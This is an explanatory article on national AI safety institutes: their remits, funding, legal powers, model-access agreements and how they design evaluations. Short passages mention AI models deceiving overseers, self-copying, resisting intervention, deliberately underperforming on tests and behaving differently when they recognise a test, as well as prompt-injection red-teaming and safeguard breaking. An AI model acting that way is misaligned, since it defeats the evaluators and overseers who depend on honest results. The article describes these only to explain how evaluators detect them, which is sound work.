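# National AI safety institutes and how they evaluate AI, set standards and benchmark explainability and accountability

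## What national AI safety institutes are

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and advises on how to make it safe. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. They work mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. "AI safety institute" is still the general term, although the two oldest institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

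The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three functions for the institute: testing advanced AI systems, doing research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan, 2025) uses the same three functions to define AI safety institutes in general.

Testing gets most of the attention. The early British list of what to test had four subjects: whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks or acquire weapons; whether it harms society, for instance through manipulation or biased outputs; whether its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests, hold up under attack; and whether it can deceive its overseers, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards,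 2026) reports that the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often handed over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, which makes sense because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses every dangerous question.

The UK government argued that a state should test AI models even though developers already test their own, because company tests followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge about national security threats, which only governments have. The government gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This aim is modest, since an institute could achieve it and leave others to decide how to respond to its findings.

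### How an institute differs from its neighbours

Unlike a regulator, AISI cannot make binding rules or punish those who break them. Its founders wrote that it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), drew a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a US regulator that crashes cars with dummies in them into walls, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national safety standards. An AI safety institute does the equivalent testing for AI but has no power to prescribe such standards.

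The European Union, by exception, put its AI Safety Unit inside the AI Office, which implements the EU's AI Act, so that testers and enforcers work in the same body. Elsewhere, the separation of testing from enforcement has drawn criticism. Kore and Dhawan report that some critics argue governments may use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation, while defenders regard them as technical support for better-informed policy. Each view could be right in different countries, depending largely on whether a regulator is ready to use an institute's findings.

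An institute is easy to confuse with a standards body, especially in the United States, where CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Companies, experts and national delegations settle AI standards in organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST, despite its name, does not settle them by itself. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a task group whose job is to write "zero drafts", early texts of standards that NIST then submits to a process led by the private sector. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes CAISSI's role as helping to write guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

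A company's own test team has the best access to its models but the least independence. In September 2026, the leaders of eight technology companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that tries to compensate for this lack of independence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this work. The reported terms include no standard for the auditor to apply.

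Private evaluators, the firms and non-profits that test models for developers, are only partly independent. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the news agency what role remains for government testers if companies have both internal teams and hired evaluators. The British institute's founding paper contains two possible answers, freedom from commercial pressure and access to state secrets. The second seems stronger, because a well-funded charity could also be free of commercial pressure and an institute has pressures of its own. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the institute's findings could suffer.

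### Foundation, spread and new names

The British institute grew out of a smaller team, which the government set up in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made the team permanent under a third name, the AI Safety Institute. The UK government announced it as the world's first AI safety institute in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. President Joe Biden's administration announced an American institute, inside NIST, the same month. The Center for AI Safety covered the new bodies in a newsletter article, *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

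Other countries soon followed. Japan founded an institute in early 2024, Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and Canada, India and others announced plans. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They compare methods and try to agree on good practice. In 2026 they completed their first joint guidance for evaluators, which they announced in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

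In 2025 the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. On 14 February the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced that the institute would have a new team on criminal misuse. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's reasoning somewhat contradictory because he said the centre would ensure that companies kept to national security standards, yet also said these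 standards would not limit innovators.

More changes followed in 2026. NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its advisory consortium of some 280 organisations, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a further step in the same direction. The Network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI kept its name, but in July the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* and its *AI Security Institute* page both record the move, though the institute's own website still lists the old department as its parent. CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn.

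Some of this is only relabelling. AISI was testing for help with weapons and cyberattacks before 2025 and still does. But the remit has also changed. The British list of 2023 included biased outputs and discrimination, whereas in 2025 the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The American centre now has duties that are unusual for a testing laboratory. According to NIST, it assesses rival countries' AI systems and represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

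The extra "S" in CAISSI stands for "Super" and comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the subject of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond that of any human. The order sets no such threshold. Its full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies SI to whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and agencies need not rewrite older documents. Both terms are therefore in use. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the day after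 the order but still includes the "AI Risk Management Framework", and California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

US law defines AI broadly. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for AI policy covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which includes a program that sorts loan applications for a bank.

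### The basic terms, with a loan as the example

That loan program is a useful example for explaining the vocabulary, because most people can picture a refused loan and the same terms apply to a frontier model. AISI and CAISI would probably not test such a program, since AISI does not focus on bias and CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

Suppose that a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The **model** is the trained network that takes in an application and produces a recommendation. The **system** is the model plus everything around it, which here includes the bank's written instructions, a link to credit records, a filter that hides the applicant's religion, and the staff who read the result. If a loan officer reviews every refusal at this bank, but a second bank using the same model sends refusals automatically, the same error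 by the model will do more damage at the second bank. This is why the Singaporean institute, in its contribution to the Network's 2026 discussions, asked how evaluators should test whole systems rather than models.

An **evaluation** is a planned test that produces evidence about what a model or system can do or tends to do. To find out whether an applicant's neighbourhood counts against them, a tester could copy 1,000 old applications, change only the postcode in each copy, and run both versions through the screener. A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. If the tester always uses the same 1,000 pairs and scores them the same way, by the share in which the recommendation changes, the bank can compare two suppliers, one scoring 2%, say, and the other 9%. The score is narrow, though, because it would be the same even if loan officers overruled the model in just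 the cases where it goes wrong. Other evaluations use no benchmark. Testers might spend a week trying to trick the screener with instructions hidden in an application form, a kind of adversarial testing called red-teaming.

Guidelines, standards and laws differ in who writes them and in what happens to a bank that ignores them. A **guideline** is advice that a bank can decline. For example, NIST or the Network could recommend that banks run paired applications before they switch a screener on. A **technical standard** is a document in which the members of a recognised standards body have agreed on requirements or methods. It might set the number of pairs and how to calculate the flip rate, in enough detail for an auditor to check the bank against it, which is called conformity assessment. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them compulsory. A **law** binds the bank, and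 a regulator or a court can penalise the bank for breaking it.

Kore and Dhawan relay a division of standards into five kinds, all of which could apply to the bank. A terminology standard would define "bias". A management standard would cover how the bank assigns responsibility for the screener. A measurement standard would specify how to calculate the flip rate, and a performance standard could set the highest acceptable rate. An interface standard would cover how the screener exchanges data with a credit agency.

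### Explainability, interpretability, transparency and accountability

People often use these four words interchangeably, and many writers treat the first two as synonyms. Distinguishing them is useful because a bank can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose the bank turns down an applicant and she asks why. **Explainability** is how well the bank can account for the system's output to her, or to the loan officer who has to defend it. A letter that reads "your debts are too high for your income" does this fairly well, because she can understand it, dispute it or pay off some debt. **Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output, and a clear letter can still be unfaithful. If a tester halves the debts in a copy of her application and the recommendation stays the same, but changing the postcode turns the refusal into an offer, the letter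 gave the wrong reason. This is a practical worry with language models because they can write a plausible reason for almost any decision.

**Interpretability** is how well somebody can understand the internal workings that lead a model to an output. Studying it usually requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that tracks the applicant's postcode, suppress it, and see whether the refusals stop. The result would be strong evidence about the cause, but the applicant couldn't use it until someone had put it into ordinary language.

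**Transparency** concerns what the bank discloses to applicants, such as whether a model screens them, what data the developer trained it on, and how often it errs. A bank could publish all of this, along with the model's weights, and still be unable to say why it refused a particular person. Full disclosure is also not always wise. In the same Network discussions, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about what a test is for and how it works, but should withhold details that would help an attacker or leak the test material. The bank has a similar problem on a small scale, because if it publishes its 1,000 pairs, a supplier can train the next model on them.

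**Accountability** is an arrangement in which an identifiable party must answer for a system's effects, can be checked, and faces consequences. For the applicant, it means that a named person has to reconsider her case, an ombudsman can look at the records, and the bank pays if it treated her unlawfully. A good explanation helps her use these rights but does not create them. The bank and the supplier may blame each other, leaving nobody to answer for the refusal, however well everyone understands the model. Accountability also has to be tested differently from explanations. A tester can learn something about explanations by running the screener repeatedly, but has to read the bank's contracts, logs and complaints files to find out who must answer for a refusal.

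## Legal powers, money and access to models

Almost no AI safety institute can legally require anyone to hand over material for testing, whether that is a bank's complaints files or an unreleased frontier model. Most rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and events in 2026 showed that a third party, the White House, could also interrupt those agreements.

### What each institute may do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statute of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel companies to share their models without new legislation. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and reports having more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government set aside £240 million for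 it in 2025, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million in the budget of October 2026. By the spring of 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its former parent department, DSIT (2026).

CAISI has no statute either, and far less money. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million, or roughly a sixth, because it adds half of a $10 million government loan that the centre is spending over two years. Transformer also estimates that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

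The EU's AI Office is the exception because it is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act (Article 91). If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and request access through the developer's API or deeper technical means, including source code (Article 92). It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose such fines.

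In the table below, the amounts for Singapore, Canada and Australia date from the launch of each body or its host. Several of the other bodies have no separate budget because they work inside a larger organisation.

| Body | Legal basis | Parent body | Budget and staff | Power to compel access | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Government decision | Cabinet Office | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | No | No |
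| US: CAISSI | Government decision | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10m a year plus a loan; under a third of AISI's staff | No | No |
| EU: AI Office | AI Act | European Commission | Commission budget; over 125 staff in 2025, for all its tasks | Yes | Yes, including fines and withdrawal of a model |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Within the agency | No | No |
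| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Within the research institute | No | No, but the science ministry can investigate and fine |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Government designation | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50m for the centre as a whole | No | No |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m over five years | No | No |
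| France: INESIA | Government decision; not a separate legal entity | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Budgets and staff of its member bodies | No | No |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry | Within the mission; researchers at partner institutions | No | No |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m to set it up | No | No |

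The ten bodies do different jobs. AISI mainly does testing and has no legal power, while the Korean, Canadian and Singaporean institutes are closer to research centres. CAISI also does testing, but it sits inside a standards office, NIST, and some in the White House would like the standards to come first. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in January 2026 that the centre should concentrate on what NIST is good at. France and India chose coordinators. France's INESIA brings together existing bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory, while the Indian institute distributes its work among universities and other partners. Only the AI Office is a regulator with enforcement powers.

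Legal power alone is a poor basis for ranking these bodies. The Commission's powers suit investigations of models that companies already offer in Europe, but they do not let it routinely examine every model before release. AISI has had access to models before release for most of its existence, without any legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, which gives developers a practical reason to grant it access.

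### How a voluntary access agreement works

The American agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US institute access to their models before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. Five of the largest American developers were therefore taking part.

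The centre, then still called CAISI, published the main terms. Developers give the government models to evaluate before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. The centre may assess the models again after release and do other research on them. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes from national security experts at several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are useful because a good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent, for example, may reveal what the government knows about making one.

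The government is supposed to learn what the models can do and how American developers compare with foreign rivals, and the developers are supposed to learn about weaknesses they may then fix. The announcement calls these fixes "voluntary product improvements". A developer that receives a worrying result has no published duty to delay the release, repair the model or tell anyone else.

The published terms also set no minimum testing period, give no rule for deciding which models qualify, and do not specify whether testers see anything beyond a model's outputs. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three agreements without explaining why.

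President Trump filled in some of these details on 2 June, for a narrower purpose. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he told officials to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose skill at cyberattacks passes a threshold that the government sets through a classified benchmark. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The 30-day limit applies to the government's head start over those partners and does not create a waiting period before public release. The access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and non-disclosure. Under the order, none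 of this may be read as authority for a compulsory licence or permit.

CAISI has no named role in the order. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered. The scheme's designers must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, among other officials. Later in the summer, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would apply only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Exempting open-weight models is strange from a tester's point of view, because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release or take it offline, but can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

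"Voluntary" also needs a qualification, because other parts of the US government have coercive powers. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a directive from the Commerce Department, which Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* describes as a temporary export restriction. The same month, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a limited rollout of its next model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". A company that has just seen a competitor lose access to its foreign market may not feel entirely free to refuse a government request, even if it is not legally binding.

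### What testers can learn at each level of access

Agreements can give testers deeper or shallower access to a model, and the depth of access limits the questions a test can answer. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work from 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let the British and American institutes evaluate the companies' safeguards, with what AISI called deep system access.

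With access to **outputs only**, testers send the model tasks and read its responses, much as a customer would. This is enough to show that a model can do something, and to estimate how often its safeguards fail against a given attack. It is much less useful for showing that a model can't do something. Suppose a model solves 12 of 100 hacking exercises. The other 88 may have been too difficult, or the model may have refused some of them or failed on purpose. If the developer then supplies a version without safeguards and it solves 30, the testers know, still from outputs alone, that the first score understated the model's ability by at least 18 exercises.

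Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often hide this **reasoning text** from customers or show them only a summary. Testers who can read it may find evidence that changes how they interpret a score. For example, they may find that in ten of the 70 exercises that the unrestricted version failed, the model had identified the right weakness but run out of time, which would be a good reason to repeat those exercises with a longer time limit. They might also find that the model had recognised an exercise from the internet and remembered the solution, or had remarked that it was probably in a test.

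Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking may find nothing wrong even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way, which only the full sequence of its steps would reveal. That record of steps is fairly solid evidence. The model's reasoning text is weaker evidence because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Testers can use it to form a suspicion, but they should then change the task to see whether the behaviour changes too.

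With white-box access, testers can train the model further on a few solved exercises to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. They can look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress the pattern, and see whether the model then behaves worse. They can also measure how much it would cost someone who stole the weights to remove the safeguards. Outputs alone would give only indirect evidence on these questions.

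Sharing a model's weights is risky for the developer, because they are among its most valuable property and a leak would be permanent. One compromise is for the testers to work on the developer's machines. Another is for the developer's staff to run the analyses that the testers request, although the testers then have to trust the people whose product they are checking. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, so CAISI can examine the internals of a model from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models it has already evaluated, without asking permission. To do the same with the closed models of OpenAI, an American company, it needs OpenAI's voluntary cooperation.

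### How Britain lost early access and got it back

AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 when it launched in the spring of 2026, but Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the problem seemed at that point to be limited to Mythos 5.1.

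On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays reporting that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and adds that neither company had responded to ITPro's questions by publication. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said that the administration wanted to examine the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

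The delay can sensibly be defended on security grounds. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it before those flaws are fixed is another place from which it could leak. But AISI's testing helps developers find out how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards work. The delay also put an ally with a long testing record behind American organisations that had already received Mythos 5.1. British officials suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. Security concerns and protectionism would both have led to the same request, so the available evidence does not show which was behind it.

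The Telegraph reported on 11 October that access was back, and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed it the next day. According to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit, Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together. The Indian Express reported that he named only one of the models the institute was now testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

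Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph, but the real gap may have been different. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, AISI was without at least one important model for almost six weeks. However, ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more generally, and OpenAI had cooperated as recently as late August. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

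A British law that compelled developers to share their models would solve only part of this problem. It could bind companies that do business in the UK, and it would help if a developer lost interest in being tested. But it could not stop the US government from restricting exports, as the Commerce Department did in June, and a developer facing conflicting orders would probably obey its home government. The Commission's powers under the AI Act have the same limit. A developer can also keep a model out of a market whose rules it dislikes, which leaves the regulator there with little to examine.

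### CAISSI's independence

The American centre does not have to work across that border, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director and lost the job four days later. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove him, and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express reports that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, then became acting director. In early November the centre still had no permanent head.

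Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the urgent decision about Anthropic's models in June. It reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. But the decision came out of a contest for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Transformer also notes that the system cards for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, which are the developers' own reports on their testing, list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This is weaker evidence, because the centre may do some of its most important work in classified settings, and developers could not publish those results.

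Critics and defenders of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House both start from this lack of influence. The defenders the Associated Press describes think an agency closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the people with access to the president made the decisions in June. An evaluator who could explain a result to them directly might have done more good than one whose report first had to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department.

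Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is presenting model safety as a matter of national security that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He pointed to the leadership of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which includes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it too depends on the president's continued interest.

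Britain's AISI is also close to the head of government. The UK government moved it to the Cabinet Office at the same time as it created an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's own office, and Transformer reported that AISI's chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Yet Transformer judges that AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, including through its work with the national cybersecurity agency. Closeness to a head of government therefore doesn't have to ruin a testing body, but it doesn't make the body easy to hold to account either. In September, Byrne (2026), chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when members were away.

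The dispute is about whether CAISSI could report a result the White House did not want, and whether anyone outside would know about it. Outsiders could judge this to some extent while the centre published its evaluations. Since the administration stopped publication in June, they have had very little evidence, and the critics' fears are hard to confirm or dismiss.

### Bills that would write the centre into law

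An executive decision created the American centre, so another could abolish it. Three proposals in Congress would establish it in statute. Senators from both parties introduced one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* notes that an earlier version had cleared a Senate committee in 2024. Kratsios told the House committee in January that codifying the centre was an important part of the president's AI agenda.

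The most generous proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published as a discussion draft in June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, somewhat more than AISI's regular budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The centre would write voluntary guidelines and standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress in the field. Transformer adds that the draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license independent auditors of AI models. The sponsors had not introduced the bill by the summer. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Transformer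 reports that most Democrats found this part too broad, which left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

Obernolte therefore moved the less controversial parts into separate legislation. The AI Security and Innovation Act would codify what the centre already does and authorise $20 million a year. Some members of the House Science Committee wanted more, but a procedural rule prevented the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The bill would also commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Two people told Transformer that some members have privately considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main task of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing.

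The bill would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Developers could still refuse to hand over a model, and other officials could still ignore the centre's results.

The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. If it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

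## How an institute designs and runs a model evaluation

Once an institute has access to a model, it has to decide what to test. Suppose officials worry that a new model could help a small criminal group break into company networks that the group lacks the skills to breach today. This worry is too vague to test because it does not specify which networks, which skills or how much help.

Two documents from 2026 give advice on turning a worry like this into a score. The American centre published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), and invited comments until the end of March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network (NAAIMES) completed its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July. It builds on the American draft and has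 more detail on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. It is written for outside evaluators and does not cover how to interpret results. Both documents are voluntary, and both deal with automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers.

### From a worry to a set of tasks

Designing a test starts with the decision it should inform. According to AISI's summary, INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators to work out who will use the result, for what decision, and which results would change what that person does next. In the example, the user could be the developer, deciding whether to strengthen the model's safeguards before release, or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), deciding what to tell companies about their defences. The developer needs to know what criminals could get out of the finished product, so its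 test should leave the safeguards on. The NCSC also has to prepare for criminals who use models without safeguards, so it would learn more from a test with them off.

Evaluators next describe the path to harm, called a threat model. The criminals would have to get into a network, move from one machine to another, take control of something valuable and avoid detection. They may already be able to do some of this, and the test should concentrate on whatever stops them now. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that risk models like this led the institute to change its cyber tests. It had been adapting public "capture the flag" challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. These were too simple and unrealistic, and had little of the monitoring a real attacker would face. AISI therefore began to build **cyber ranges**, simulated networks in which a model has to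 carry out an attack from start to finish.

The Network then asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, list what they have left out, and measure the components separately. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI cautioned that it might still be good at attacking such equipment. A separate test that started at the equipment could have settled the question.

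Few outside evaluators will write their own tasks, so the Network suggests surveying public benchmarks. Evaluators should read some of a benchmark's items, check how they are graded, and ask whether the benchmark measures the ability in question or only something related to it. They should also consider whether the questions may have leaked into the model's training data, and whether the benchmark is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too high to be distinguished.

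A human baseline makes a model's score easier to interpret. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), human experts, most of them with PhDs, scored 38% on open-ended biology questions and 48% on chemistry ones. Without this baseline, a model that scored 45% in biology would look mediocre, even though it had outscored the experts.

The Network also warns that automatic grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score. The warning seems too weak for cyber tests, where it is easy to check whether a model obtained a secret file but much harder to judge whether a competent security team would have noticed.

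### What each kind of test can show

**Question sets** are the cheapest tests to run and the easiest to compare across models. AISI's biology and chemistry sets each have more than 280 questions, on topics such as laboratory techniques and experimental design. In October 2026 the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as Scale's first benchmark with the American centre. Question sets mainly show what a model knows, so a model could answer every question about network security and still fail to navigate a real network.

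For this reason AISI also sets longer written tasks, such as a full protocol for a laboratory experiment. Two grading models score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores.

In **agent tasks**, the model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. These tasks can show which steps a model fails at. AISI asked models to design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. The models could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to join them in the right order. A cyber range is a large agent task set in a whole network.

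**Safeguard tests** measure how much effort it takes to make a model help with something it should refuse. By late 2025 AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested, but experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as they did for another model released six months earlier. The amount of effort is more informative than a pass or a fail, because somebody with a month may find a way through that testers didn't find in a week.

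The Network's guidance covers only automated tests, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It leaves safeguard tests, agent tasks and uplift studies to other documents, a gap that matters because institutes increasingly rely on these harder tests. AI 800-2 does include agents, and AISI reports that the Network will turn to agents next.

### Measuring uplift in people

None of the tests described so far measures how much better the criminals would do with the model than without it. Measuring this difference, called uplift, requires human participants. Researchers recruit volunteers with roughly the same skills as the people they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model and the internet, while the control group gets only the internet. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and graders score the results without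 knowing who was in which group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group did better simply because its members were more talented.

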